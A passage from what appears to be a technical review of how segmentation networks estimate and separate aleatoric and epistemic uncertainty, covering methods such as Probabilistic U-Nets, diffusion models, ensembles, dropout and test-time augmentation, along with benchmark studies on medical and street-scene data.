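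Kohl and colleagues checked the frequencies on street scenes where they knew the true values. They randomly renamed five classes, for example from "car" to "car 2", with fixed probabilities. This gave 32 variants of each mask, with probabilities from 0.5% to 10.9%. The Probabilistic U-Net drew even the rare variants at close to their true frequencies. An ensemble of ordinary U-Nets did not, because its members trained independently and each learned only the most likely variant. Random dropout, a technique described below, produced masks that mixed several variants within one object. These comparisons count against using an epistemic method to generate the plausible masks.

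A single short *z* works less well when many parts of an image vary independently. *A Hierarchical Probabilistic U-Net for Modeling Multi-Scale Ambiguities* (2019) instead uses hidden variables at several scales. This raised an IoU-based score from 0.13 to 0.60 on microscope images of packed nerve cells, where the task is to separate each cell from its neighbours. Valiuddin and colleagues describe another weakness, in which some of the hidden numbers can stop carrying information during training, so the samples vary less than they should.

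Hu, Worrall and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Uncertainty Quantification for Segmentation with Multiple Annotations*, trained the Probabilistic U-Net more directly on annotator disagreement. They defined a pixel's true aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the annotators' labels, which is 0.25 if two out of four mark it. Training the model to match this variance worked poorly. Since the variance of a yes-or-no label depends only on its mean, they added a penalty for the gap between the model's average probability and the fraction of annotators who marked the pixel. On lung scans, the estimated and actual maps of disagreement had a correlation of 0.669, compared with 0.597 for Kendall and Gal's method, whose maps had roughly the right shape but tended to understate the uncertainty. The target is crude with only four annotators, though, because a pixel that 10% of all radiologists would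 mark gets a target of 0 about two times in three.

### Drawing masks by removing noise

Diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, can also produce whole masks. During training, the program takes an annotator's mask and adds a little noise at each of many steps. In the Gaussian version that Valiuddin and colleagues describe, step *t* is

yₜ = √αₜ yₜ₋₁ + √(1 − αₜ) ε,

with αₜ slightly below 1, until almost nothing of the mask remains. A network learns to undo these steps with the original image as a guide. To segment a new scan, the program starts from pure noise and runs the learned steps. A different start may lead to a different mask, and if training has gone well, common readings of the scan appear more often than rare ones.

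*Ambiguous Medical Image Segmentation using Diffusion Models* (2023) applied diffusion to masks from several experts and needed no separate prior net at test time. *Stochastic Segmentation with Conditional Categorical Diffusion Models* (Zbinden, Doorenbos and colleagues, 2023) replaced the Gaussian noise with noise on the class labels and reported the best results on LIDC-IDRI at the time. *Diffusion Based Ambiguous Image Segmentation* (2025) compares diffusion variants on the same lung lesions to find which works best. *Volumetric Directional Diffusion* (2026) starts from a reference outline of the organ or lesion and diffuses only the deviation from it, which keeps the samples close to plausible anatomy. That seems better suited to disagreement about a border than about whether a lesion exists.

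The main drawback of diffusion is that it needs many steps. In *Flow Stochastic Segmentation Networks*, De Sousa Ribeiro, Todd and colleagues (2025) reduce the computation by combining step-by-step sampling with the SSN. A large network runs once per image and outputs an independent Gaussian for every score. A network about a hundredth of its size then turns a draw from these Gaussians into a coherent mask, and ten steps are enough for competitive results. Sampling is about ten times as efficient as with the model of Zbinden and colleagues. On LIDC-IDRI, the energy distance was 0.181, compared with 0.225 for the original SSN and 0.252 for the Probabilistic U-Net.

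Adding columns to *P* does not easily improve the SSN. In the same paper, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the effective number of independent ways in which the sampled masks can vary grows more slowly than the number of columns. On artificial images whose true covariance had rank 12, an SSN with two columns drew shapes that never occurred in the data. On the lung scans, a higher rank made the SSN collapse to a single mask.

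### Labels instead of a sensor model

Every method so far learns aleatoric uncertainty from pairs of images and labels. If the labeled boundary in the training data falls sometimes on one side of a blurred edge and sometimes on the other, the network learns to spread its predictions at similar edges. These methods don't need the exposure time, the photon count or the distribution of the sensor noise. On their conference poster, Kendall and Gal say that a more precise sensor could explain aleatoric uncertainty away, but their penalty doesn't model the sensor. It doesn't distinguish between a noisy pixel, a wall behind leaves and a vague rule about carports, because in each case the image doesn't determine the label.

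Kendall and Gal's method adds noise to the scores, and diffusion models add it to the masks. Both leave the photograph unchanged, and how much their outputs vary for a given photograph depends on what the network learned from the labels. In input-noise simulation, the experimenter adds noise to the photograph and chooses the noise level beforehand.

Learning from labels also has drawbacks. The labels have to contain the ambiguity, though not necessarily within each image. When Monteiro and colleagues trained the SSN on one outline per scan instead of four, its energy distance worsened from 0.225 to 0.365, but was still far better than the plain U-Net's 0.698 in the same test. The network could still learn about disagreement because different radiologists had outlined similar nodules in different scans. The estimates also depend on how the labels were collected. Kohl and colleagues used outlines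 from a second reading, in which the radiologists saw one another's anonymised marks and could revise their own. That probably reduced the disagreement, and a network trained on these outlines would learn the reduced level. If a hospital buys a less noisy scanner, the network's estimates will still reflect the old one until somebody retrains it.

### Several plausible networks

A network with one set of weights can predict the wrong spread of outlines. For a type of tumour absent from its training data, it may produce a hundred outlines, all in the wrong place. Epistemic methods therefore vary the weights. In Bayesian terms, the training data determine a posterior, a probability distribution over all possible weights, and the ideal prediction averages over it. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a large network, so each method instead uses a set of networks that takes less computation.

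**Monte Carlo dropout** randomly switches off some of the network's units in each run. Dropout normally prevents overfitting during training, but this method also keeps it on at test time, so each run uses a slightly different network. Kendall and Gal used it for their epistemic maps, with a dropout rate of 0.2 and 50 runs per image. It required no extra training, but prediction took about 50 times as long. A single run on a 640 × 480 image took 150 milliseconds, so 50 runs take over seven seconds, too slow for a moving car. Prediction is faster if only the last layers use dropout, because the earlier layers then run only once. The method assumes that networks with random units missing resemble draws from the posterior. But people usually find the dropout rate by trial and error or set it to 0.5, as Valiuddin and colleagues note, and the variation in the outputs depends mainly on the size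 of the weights. How much the runs disagree therefore partly reflects choices that have little to do with how much the network has learned.

**Deep ensembles** consist of several networks trained from different random starting weights, usually with the training images in a different order too. An ensemble of ten needs ten training runs, ten stored sets of weights and ten predictions per image. Some researchers reduce the computation by saving the network at several points in one training run, or by letting the members share their early layers, but such members are likely to make more of the same mistakes. The uncertainty estimate depends on a handful of training runs giving a fair sample of the functions compatible with the data. The members usually have the same architecture and training images, so they may all agree on a wrong answer.

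**SWAG** (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) needs only one training run. After the network has reached a good solution, training continues at a fairly high learning rate so that the weights keep moving around it, and the program records them at intervals. It then fits a Gaussian to the recorded weights, with a covariance in the same low-rank-plus-diagonal form as the SSN's Σ. To make a prediction, the program draws several sets of weights from this Gaussian and runs the network with each. This requires a longer training run, memory for the recorded weights and one run per draw. SWAG assumes that the spread of the recorded weights matches the shape of the posterior, although the spread also depends on the learning rate. Because all the draws come from near one solution, they can miss quite different solutions that a separate training run might find.

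**The Laplace approximation** also fits a Gaussian around one solution, but it takes the spread from the curvature of the training penalty. The data determine a weight precisely if the penalty rises steeply when that weight changes, whereas many values would do about as well if the penalty stays nearly flat. For a single weight, a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a curvature of 4 gives 0.5. For the whole network, the covariance is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives. The Hessian can be computed after training, so the method can be applied to an already trained network.

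The difficulty is the size of the Hessian, which has 10¹⁴ entries for a network with ten million weights. Keeping only its diagonal solves that problem, but for segmentation the standard way of computing the diagonal scales with the square of the number of pixels, which makes it impractical even at 64 × 64. Zepf, Wanna and colleagues (2023), in *Laplacian Segmentation Networks Improve Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, found an approximation that scales linearly with the number of pixels and works for U-Nets. Keeping only the diagonal ignores how changes in one weight could compensate for changes in another. They also left the layers that output the SSN's covariance out of the Gaussian, so the method doesn't represent uncertainty about those layers' weights.

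### Both parts in one run

Most of the aleatoric methods can be combined with any of the epistemic ones. Zepf and colleagues tried nine combinations, pairing each of three models (a plain U-Net and two kinds of SSN) with ensembles, dropout and Laplace. For each combination, the program draws several networks and then draws several score maps from the distribution each network produces. It then computes the entropy split at each pixel.

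The averaging has to happen in the right order. The example below gives the probability that one pixel shows a building, for two networks with four draws each.

| Network | Its four draws | Mean | Entropy of the mean (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.000 |
| B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.881 |

The program first averages the draws within each network, because their mean is that network's prediction. The expected entropy is the average of 1.000 and 0.881, which is 0.941 bits. The overall mean is 0.6, with a total entropy of 0.971 bits, so the mutual information is only 0.030 bits. It is this low because the networks make similar predictions, both of which mark the pixel as ambiguous. If the program instead treated all eight draws as separate models, each would have an entropy of 0.469 bits and the mutual information would be 0.502 bits. More than half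 of the total would then count as epistemic, although most of that share comes from the variation that each network learned from the annotators.

Hu and colleagues split the variance instead of the entropy, averaging in the same order. The aleatoric part is the mean of p(1 − p) over the networks, here 0.23. The epistemic part is the variance of p across the networks, here 0.01. They add up to the total variance, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

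Drawing too few masks from each network also inflates the epistemic part. Suppose ten identical networks each have a true probability of 0.5 at some pixel. If the program estimates each probability from only four finished masks, the estimates will differ by chance, and the mutual information will average about 0.2 bits when it should be zero. With 100 masks per network, the average falls below 0.01 bits. An SSN can supply 100 masks with little computation, since one run of the network yields the whole distribution of scores. A diffusion model that takes 50 steps per mask needs 50,000 runs to draw 100 masks from each of ten networks.

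The split also works on one pixel at a time, so it discards the coherence of the sampled masks, however many the program draws.

Published work sometimes mixes up the parts. Kendall and Gal describe the entropy of the averaged dropout predictions as a summary of epistemic uncertainty in classification. Kahl and colleagues point out that this entropy measures total uncertainty, so treating it as epistemic contradicts the split. For a single SSN, which has only one set of weights, they use a different convention. They treat the mutual information between the label and the random scores as the aleatoric part, because it measures how much the sampled masks differ, and the entropy left within each sample as the epistemic part. This makes sense if the differences between the samples capture all of the ambiguity. But a single network can also represent ambiguity by giving a border pixel a probability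 near 0.5 in every sample, which the convention would count as epistemic. Something like this may have happened on their lung scans, where the supposedly epistemic measure picked up the radiologists' disagreement at the borders.

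## Do the two estimates come apart in practice?

The entropy split gives every pixel an aleatoric and an epistemic estimate, even if the two always rise and fall together. To test whether they are separate, researchers change one cause of uncertainty and check which estimate changes. Suppose half of the training masks include carports and half leave them out. The aleatoric estimate should rise at the carports, and the epistemic estimate should stay about the same. If the network instead gets only a tenth of the training images, or has to segment a desert village, only the epistemic estimate should rise. Researchers call the estimates entangled when they don't follow this pattern.

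It is hard to change only one cause of uncertainty. Removing training images works fairly well, because the test images stay as ambiguous as before. Blurring the test images works less well, because blur both hides detail and makes the images unfamiliar. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026), a study of brain scans, notes that poor image quality in general increases aleatoric uncertainty but may also affect an ensemble's members differently, which increases their disagreement.

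### Three changes to a set of liver scans

Cangalovic, Thielke and Meine (2023), in *Comparative evaluation of uncertainty estimation and decomposition methods on liver segmentation*, trained U-Nets with Monte Carlo dropout to segment the liver in CT scans, using 32 scans for training and 33 for testing. They reduced the training data by retraining the networks on six scans and on two. They added ambiguity by enlarging the liver by 7.5 mm on every side in half of the training masks, as if two clinics had followed different rules. They created a distribution shift by rotating the test scans by 180 degrees.

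| Change | Epistemic estimate | Aleatoric estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less training data | Significantly higher | Marginally higher |
| Half of the masks enlarged | Slightly higher | Substantially higher |
| Test scans turned by 180° | Considerably higher | Slightly lower |

In every row, the matching estimate changed most. The smaller changes also have plausible explanations. Networks trained on two or six scans missed more of the liver lesions, and the aleatoric estimate was high around the missed lesions. Networks trained on both kinds of mask had learned two outlines, and they disagreed slightly along each. The result is encouraging, but Cangalovic and colleagues created the ambiguity themselves, compared only averages over whole scans, and had no map of where experts would actually disagree.

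Cangalovic and colleagues also tested an extra network output, related to Kendall and Gal's learned noise, whose value several earlier studies had used directly as the aleatoric estimate. This output shrinks the scores wherever the network predicts errors, which pushes the probabilities towards 0.5. When they enlarged half of the masks, its value should have risen but fell on average, and it varied widely among three networks trained in the same way. The expected entropy of the same networks rose as it should. The extra output is unreliable because it captures only part of the ambiguity. Halving a score difference of 2 gives the same probability as leaving a difference of 1 unchanged, so training doesn't favour either.

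The choice of training loss mattered even more. Many medical networks train with the Dice loss, which rewards overlap between the predicted mask and the true one and tends to make the network overconfident. With this loss, the two maps swapped patterns, so the epistemic estimate followed the border of the liver and the aleatoric estimate shrank to a faint line.

### Simulated ambiguity and real ambiguity

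In ValUES, Kahl and colleagues test whether each method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates capture ambiguity, and whether they capture distribution shift. If the estimates are separate, the aleatoric one should capture only ambiguity and the epistemic one only shift.

For ambiguity, they correlated each uncertainty map with a map of the variance among annotators. For shift, they used the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

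The first of Kahl and colleagues' three datasets was a toy dataset of 3D images of spheres whose borders faded outwards. Three simulated annotators drew each sphere at different sizes, the smallest 10% of the size of the largest. The unfamiliar test images contained cubes, other shades of grey or spheres partly outside the frame. The second dataset contained 901 lung nodules, each outlined by four radiologists. In one version, the networks trained on solid nodules, and non-solid ones appeared only in the test set. In another, they trained on benign nodules, and malignant ones appeared only in the test set. The third dataset paired street scenes from the video game GTA V with real ones from the Cityscapes dataset. To make the game's labels ambiguous, Kahl and colleagues used Kohl's random renaming, which changed "car" to "car 2" with a probability of one third.

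The table gives the results for an ensemble of five networks. The AUROC values use the most uncertain patch in each image.

| Test | Estimate | Toy spheres | Lung nodules (solid to non-solid) | Street scenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation with annotators | Expected entropy | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Correlation with annotators | Mutual information | 0.51 | 0.39 | −0.23 |
| AUROC for shift | Expected entropy | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
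| AUROC for shift | Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.91 |

The estimates separate well on the toy data. The AUROC values in that column come from networks trained on both sharp and blurred spheres, and the familiar test images included both kinds. Expected entropy was useless for detecting the shift there, because a familiar sphere with a blurred border had more entropy than an unfamiliar cube with a sharp one. The blur had little effect on mutual information. When Kahl and colleagues removed all blur from the training and test images, expected entropy detected the shift almost as well as mutual information did, with an AUROC of 0.94 against 0.95. This is because any uncertainty indicates something new when the familiar images are unambiguous. Separating the estimates therefore helps most when the familiar images are ambiguous.

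The results were less clear for lung nodules. Mutual information correlated with the radiologists' disagreement nearly as well as expected entropy did, and the gap was even smaller with dropout instead of an ensemble (0.46 against 0.52). Both of the ensemble's estimates had an AUROC of 0.89 for detecting the shift from benign to malignant nodules. Radiologists mostly disagree in a thin rim around a nodule, and networks are also likely to disagree there, so any uncertainty map with high values at borders will match the annotators fairly well. In the toy images, the annotators disagreed over a much broader band.

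In the street scenes, mutual information didn't follow the renamed objects at all, as it should. But expected entropy followed them only weakly for most methods, because their maps were brightest at the borders of objects, while the ambiguity covered whole cars and pavements. The SSN's maps covered the whole objects, and its correlation was 0.70. The ensemble detected the real streets well, but dropout didn't. When Kahl and colleagues summed the uncertainty over the image, dropout's mutual information had an AUROC of 0.51, lower than the 0.68 for its expected entropy.

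Kahl and colleagues conclude that separation works on simulated data but doesn't necessarily carry over to real data. Christensen and colleagues object to how ValUES simulated ambiguity in the street scenes. Nothing in the picture affects whether a car becomes "car 2", so one line of code that gives a third of every car's probability to the second name would represent the ambiguity perfectly. Real ambiguity varies from place to place, and the network has to learn where it is. This is a fair criticism of the street scenes, but it doesn't apply to the lung scans, where the disagreement came from real radiologists and the separation was weakest.

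Their other two criticisms concern the methods. ValUES tested aleatoric and epistemic methods one at a time, although a hospital that wants both estimates would combine the methods. It also applied the entropy split to a single SSN, with the labels of the two parts swapped. Christensen and colleagues found no theoretical basis for splitting the output of a model that has no epistemic component. In their own tests, they saw no clear sign that the split was meaningful for such models, whether or not they swapped the labels.

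### Nineteen combinations on three medical datasets

Christensen and colleagues paired four aleatoric methods (a plain softmax U-Net, an SSN, a Probabilistic U-Net and a diffusion model) with five epistemic options (an ensemble of five networks, Monte Carlo dropout, SWAG, a version of SWAG that keeps only the diagonal of the covariance, and no epistemic method). They could use 19 of the 20 pairs, because the uncertainty of a single softmax network can't be split into aleatoric and epistemic parts. All the networks had the same basic design and about 16 million weights, so differences in size couldn't explain the results.

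Christensen and colleagues trained every combination five times on each of three datasets. The first has 15,096 slices from lung scans, and the second has 2,260 slices from MRI scans of tumours behind the nose. The third, Chákṣu, has 1,345 photographs of the retina in which five eye specialists outlined the optic disc and the cup inside it. For the retina, the unfamiliar images came from two other makes of camera. For the other two datasets, they altered the test images with noise, blur, contrast changes or typical scanner artefacts. These alterations may add real ambiguity, so the retinal photographs are probably the cleaner test.

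Theory recommends a different measure for each of their three tasks: mutual information for detecting unfamiliar images, expected entropy for matching the annotators' disagreement, and total entropy for calibration, because a prediction can be wrong for either reason. Christensen and colleagues compared the score *U*c of the recommended measure with the score *U*i of one that theory doesn't recommend, and turned the comparison into a single number, the entanglement proxy:

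Δ = s · [arctan(*U*c / *U*i) − π/4] / (π/4).

The sign *s* is 1 if a high score is good and −1 if a low score is good, as for calibration error. Equal scores give Δ = 0. If mutual information has an AUROC of 0.8 for detecting unfamiliar images and expected entropy has an AUROC of 0.6, Δ is 0.18. If the scores are swapped, Δ is −0.18. A higher Δ suggests less entanglement.

Christensen and colleagues warn that the proxy doesn't measure how strongly the two estimates depend on each other, and that the task, the capacity of the network or the entropy split itself may affect it. They therefore use it only to compare combinations under the same conditions. The formula also uses only the ratio of the scores, so AUROC values of 0.6 and 0.45 also give 0.18, although an epistemic estimate with an AUROC of 0.6 is of little use. Even perfect separation doesn't give a value of 1. If mutual information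 detected every unfamiliar image and expected entropy did no better than guessing, the scores would be 1 and 0.5, and Δ would be only 0.41.

The recommended measure did better than the alternative in most cases, so the theory is of some use. The table gives the average rank of some combinations over the three tasks, where 1 is best and 19 is worst. The first number in each cell is for performance with the recommended measures, and the second is for the proxy.

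| Combination | Lung | Nose tumour | Retina |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax ensemble | 4.8 / 6.4 | 1.6 / 4.8 | 2.5 / 5.0 |
| SSN ensemble | 7.9 / 10.3 | 2.8 / 5.1 | 5.5 / 5.6 |
| Diffusion ensemble | 3.7 / 6.5 | 7.8 / 7.7 | 9.8 / 7.5 |
| Probabilistic U-Net ensemble | 8.4 / 9.1 | 12.6 / 6.7 | 6.9 / 6.2 |
| Softmax with dropout | 10.5 / 9.9 | 4.3 / 8.4 | 5.4 / 10.2 |

The ensemble of plain softmax networks did best overall, in performance and on the proxy. Christensen and colleagues conclude that it is good enough unless someone needs a model that can sample whole masks. However, SSNs and diffusion models are designed to sample coherent masks, and none of the three tasks scores the masks themselves. Training five networks also takes five times the computation of training one, and the researchers suggest dropout as a substitute that needs less computation.

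If the estimates were fully separate, how well a network detects unfamiliar images would depend only on its epistemic method. Ensembles formed their own group, but results for the other combinations also clustered by aleatoric method, most clearly on the lung scans. The way a network represented the radiologists' disagreement therefore affected how well its supposedly epistemic estimate detected altered scans.

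The epistemic estimates were also very small. Their mean was less than 0.2 times the mean aleatoric uncertainty in every combination with an epistemic method, even on the unfamiliar images. If the mean aleatoric uncertainty is 0.5 bits, for example, the mean epistemic uncertainty is below 0.1 bits, so the total is close to the aleatoric part. Christensen and colleagues call this epistemic collapse and suspect that it causes some of the entanglement, especially in calibration, where the total could add little information beyond the aleatoric part. Multiplying the epistemic part by a constant before adding it to the aleatoric part didn't help.

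A low ratio doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong, because networks trained on thousands of similar slices may have little left to learn. It also needn't harm the detection of unfamiliar images, since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and would stay the same if every epistemic value were divided by 100.

The ratio was lower for softmax networks than for the models that draw masks. Part of that difference may come from drawing only ten samples from each network, which inflates the epistemic part. At a pixel with a true probability of 0.5, the inflation could be up to about 0.07 bits. A softmax network outputs its probability directly, so it doesn't have this problem.

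### Evidence from image classification

Classification allows larger experiments than segmentation because each photograph needs only one label. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared 18 methods on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For the 12 methods that produce a range of plausible predictions, they computed the entropy split for every image and then the rank correlation between the two parts, which is 1 when both put the images in the same order. The correlations were between 0.78 and 0.99. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 11 of the 12 methods had a correlation of at least 0.88.

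Some correlation between the two estimates is expected. Ambiguous photographs are rarer than clear ones in ImageNet, so a network has fewer similar examples to learn from and may well have higher uncertainty about them, both aleatoric and epistemic. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this unavoidable part by correlating disagreement among human labellers with the networks' epistemic uncertainty, and found at most 0.45. This figure is indirect because it depends on the networks' own epistemic estimates, but it is well below 0.78.

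They also found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between the uncertainty of an ordinary network and the estimate from the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. This shows that the two estimates needn't be strongly correlated on the same images. However, the Mahalanobis method had an advantage because it had trained on the same kind and strength of image corruption that the test used, and it lost its lead when the corruption became stronger. The aleatoric estimates were weak too. For almost all methods, their rank correlation with the human labellers' disagreement was between 0.37 and 0.46.

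The two estimates could correctly be highly correlated across images if difficult images really are uncertain in both ways. De Jong, Sabatelli and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in *Measuring Uncertainty Disentanglement Error in Classification* by changing the causes of uncertainty directly. They used four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and a set of brain recordings, and four ways of obtaining plausible networks. For each, they compared the entropy split with Kendall and Gal's noisy scores.

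In the first experiment, they trained on between 1% and 100% of the data. The aleatoric estimate should have stayed level, but on CIFAR-10 it rose with the amount of data for every method. In the second, they shuffled a growing share of the labels, and the aleatoric estimate usually rose, as it should. With noisy scores, the epistemic estimate rose along with it, so the method completely failed to separate the two. With the entropy split, the epistemic estimate stayed fairly low on CIFAR-10, but across all the datasets its correlation with the loss of accuracy was still about 0.6, where the ideal is zero.

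The third experiment left one class of CIFAR-10 out of the training data and tested how well each estimate could detect images of that class. An aleatoric estimate should do no better than guessing, because the network never saw how ambiguous the class is. But for the ensemble, expected entropy, the aleatoric estimate, had an AUROC of 0.689, almost as high as the 0.701 for mutual information, the epistemic estimate.

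de Jong and colleagues combine the first two experiments into a disentanglement error. For each estimate they compute the correlation *r* between the network's certainty and its accuracy as the amount of data or label noise changes, and then measure the distance from the ideal value:

DE = |r(aleatoric, data) − 0| + |r(epistemic, data) − 1| + |r(aleatoric, noise) − 1| + |r(epistemic, noise) − 0|.

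The best average was 0.409, for ensembles with the entropy split, and the worst was 0.729, for dropout with noisy scores. These values are probably averages of the four terms, because they are too small to be sums of the correlations that the paper reports. If so, the best method did only slightly better than two identical estimates that tracked accuracy perfectly in both experiments. Their four terms would be 1, 0, 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5.

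These findings don't contradict the liver study, because Cangalovic and colleagues tested which estimate moved most, while de Jong and colleagues also penalise any movement of the other one. An estimate can pass the first test and fail the second. Both experiments also average over a dataset, and Mucsányi's correlations show that the estimates can still be nearly interchangeable for individual images. The true epistemic uncertainty is unknown in all of these studies, so Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, built 13 partly synthetic datasets on which they can calculate it.

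### The form of the entropy measures

Christensen and colleagues cite three explanations for entanglement from earlier work. The best supported is that the entropy measures make the two estimates depend on each other. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics of the split but argue that its two terms don't measure what their names suggest.

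With two classes, the total entropy can't exceed 1 bit, so if the expected entropy is 0.9 bits, the mutual information can be at most 0.1 bits, however little the networks have learned.

The aleatoric estimate also depends on how much information the learner has. Wimmer and colleagues consider a learner with no information, which treats every probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The true aleatoric uncertainty could then be anything from 0 to 1 bit. The split still gives an expected entropy of 0.72 bits and a mutual information of only 0.28 bits, so most of the uncertainty counts as aleatoric even though the learner has no evidence of ambiguity.

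Now suppose the learner sees ten labels for pixels identical to this one, all of them "building". By Bayes' rule, the expected entropy falls to 0.36 bits and the mutual information to 0.05 bits. The extra data has halved the aleatoric estimate, even though the pixel is exactly as ambiguous as before. This example also helps interpret Christensen's low ratios. Even for the learner who knows nothing, the epistemic part is only 0.39 times the aleatoric part, so a ratio just below 0.2 isn't as close to zero as it seems.

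In practice, networks don't behave like this ideal learner. De Jong and colleagues found that the aleatoric estimate rose with more training data, whereas it falls in the example. The rise probably occurs because networks trained on few images are often overconfident. So the form of the measures explains why the aleatoric estimate changes with the amount of data, but not whether it rises or falls.

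The softmax function explains Mucsányi's high correlations better than the upper limit on total entropy, which forces one part down when the other is near its maximum and so should make the correlation negative. Suppose two networks each score two classes, and the difference between the two scores is 0.5 above some average for one network and 0.5 below it for the other. If the average is 0, their probabilities for the first class are 0.62 and 0.38, and the mutual information is 0.044 bits. If the average is 5, the probabilities are 0.996 and 0.989, and the mutual information is 0.001 bits. The networks' scores differ by the same amount in both cases, but the mutual information is about 36 times as large when the prediction is close to 0.5. Expected entropy is also highest there, so the two estimates rise and fall together across images.

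### Collapse in large networks

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, explains how epistemic uncertainty can end up in the aleatoric estimate. If half of a large collection of networks give a pixel a building probability of 0.3 and half give it 0.7, the total entropy is 1 bit, the expected entropy 0.88 bits and the mutual information 0.12 bits. If the networks are then sorted at random into groups of 16, and each group's average prediction is treated as the output of one model, most of the differences cancel within the groups. The averages typically lie within about 0.05 of 0.5, so the mutual information between groups falls to about 0.007 bits and the expected entropy rises to 0.993 bits.

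The disagreement still exists, but it is now inside the groups. For any set of groups,

disagreement among all networks = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups.

Someone who sees only the group averages measures the first term on the right and counts the second as aleatoric. Kirsch demonstrated this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. As the groups became larger, mutual information on unfamiliar photographs of house numbers fell sharply, and detection of those photographs slowly got worse.

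Kirsch suspects that a single wide network does something similar, because its layers average over many units. In an experiment with handwritten digits, wider networks had about the same accuracy as narrow ones but lower mutual information. Kirsch could also recover some of the lost disagreement by splitting large trained networks into smaller, more varied ones, but grants that other explanations would also fit. Despite their lower mutual information, the wider networks were slightly better at detecting unfamiliar pictures of clothes, so the epistemic estimate can shrink without becoming less useful.

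Christensen's results support this explanation only in part. As the explanation predicts, ensembles had less severe collapse than dropout and better values on the proxy. But the softmax ensemble had the best proxy values overall, even though softmax networks had more severe collapse than the models that draw masks. The experiment also can't show whether large networks are the cause, because all the networks were about the same size. Training otherwise identical segmentation networks at several widths would test this.

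### Training on labels alone

The third explanation concerns the training penalty. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022), Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman examine networks designed to predict their own epistemic uncertainty. Such a network outputs a distribution over probabilities instead of a single probability, and training adjusts that distribution to fit the labels.

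Labels contain no direct information about epistemic uncertainty. Suppose that one network's distribution over the building probability is concentrated entirely at 0.7, and another's is split equally between 0.5 and 0.9. Both give the label "building" an overall probability of 0.7, so a penalty based on that probability is the same for both, whatever the labels are. Training can push the average towards the right value, but the labels don't determine how wide the distribution around it should be. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman add that most methods have settings that directly control the amount of epistemic uncertainty, which makes the estimate largely arbitrary.

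That last remark also applies to the dropout rate, but the main argument doesn't extend to ensembles, because each member predicts a single probability. None of Christensen's 19 combinations trains a network to predict its own epistemic uncertainty, so this argument can't explain the entanglement they found. The liver study shows that the choice of loss matters, but through a different mechanism. The Dice loss reversed the two maps by making the networks overconfident.

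## Does perturbing the input at test time measure aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty?

Ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation vary a network's weights and keep the image fixed. Other methods keep one trained network, change the image slightly many times, and estimate uncertainty from the variation in the outputs. When the changes are the flips, rotations and added noise also used to enlarge training sets, this is called test-time augmentation. Researchers disagree about whether it measures aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. The disagreement also applies to input-noise simulation, which only adds noise.

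### One scan as a sample of many

The best-known case for the aleatoric reading comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation* (not the group that built the Berlin dataset). They start from a model of how a scanner produces an image:

X = T_β(X₀) + e.

Here X₀ is a hidden image of the patient in a particular position, T_β is a spatial transformation with parameters β, such as an angle of rotation, and *e* is noise. The scanner records only X. If the patient's angle or the noise had been different, the same anatomy would have produced a different X, and the network might have drawn a different outline. Wang and colleagues leave blur and loss of resolution out of the model because they consider them less important for recognising objects.

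To find out how much the outline depends on position and noise, the program runs the model backwards. In run *n* it draws βₙ and eₙ from prior distributions that the researchers chose beforehand, and computes

yₙ = T_βₙ( f( T_βₙ⁻¹(X − eₙ) ) ),

where *f* is the trained network. In words, it subtracts the noise, undoes the transformation, segments the result and transforms the mask back so that it lines up with the original scan. The final mask takes the most frequent label at each pixel, and the uncertainty is the entropy of the label frequencies. If 14 of 20 runs label a pixel as brain, the entropy is 0.88 bits.

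Subtracting eₙ makes the scan noisier, because the program draws eₙ independently of X and therefore of the noise already in the scan. If the real and simulated noise each have a standard deviation of 0.05, the noise in the image the network receives has a standard deviation of about 0.07. Recovering the hidden image would require the distribution of the noise given the scan, which is much harder to obtain.

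For scans of fetal brains, Wang and colleagues flipped each axis with a probability of one half and drew the rotation angle from the full circle, because a fetus can lie in any direction. They drew the scale between 0.8 and 1.2 and gave the noise a standard deviation of 0.05, on scans whose intensities they had normalised to a standard deviation of 1. They justify the 0.05 by noting that a smoothed scan has a standard deviation of about 0.95, so they apparently subtracted 0.95 from 1. But if the noise is independent of the smooth part, their variances add, and the noise would have a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.95²), or about 0.31. The true figure is probably lower, because smoothing also removes fine anatomical detail. Still, 0.05 could be wrong by a large factor, and the spread of the outputs depends on it.

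### Brain scans with augmentation and with dropout

Wang and colleagues compared augmentation with Monte Carlo dropout on two tasks. In the first, networks trained on MRI slices from 40 pregnancies outlined the fetal brain in slices from 16 others, with 20 runs per image. More runs hardly improved accuracy. In the second, networks outlined brain tumours in 50 three-dimensional scans, with 40 runs each. The table gives the Dice score (twice the area shared by the predicted and correct masks, divided by the sum of their areas) as a percentage.

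| Method | Fetal brain (U-Net) | Brain tumour (3D U-Net) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single prediction | 91.93 | 88.43 |
| Dropout | 92.00 | 88.52 |
| Test-time augmentation | 92.88 | 89.41 |
| Both | 92.90 | 89.60 |

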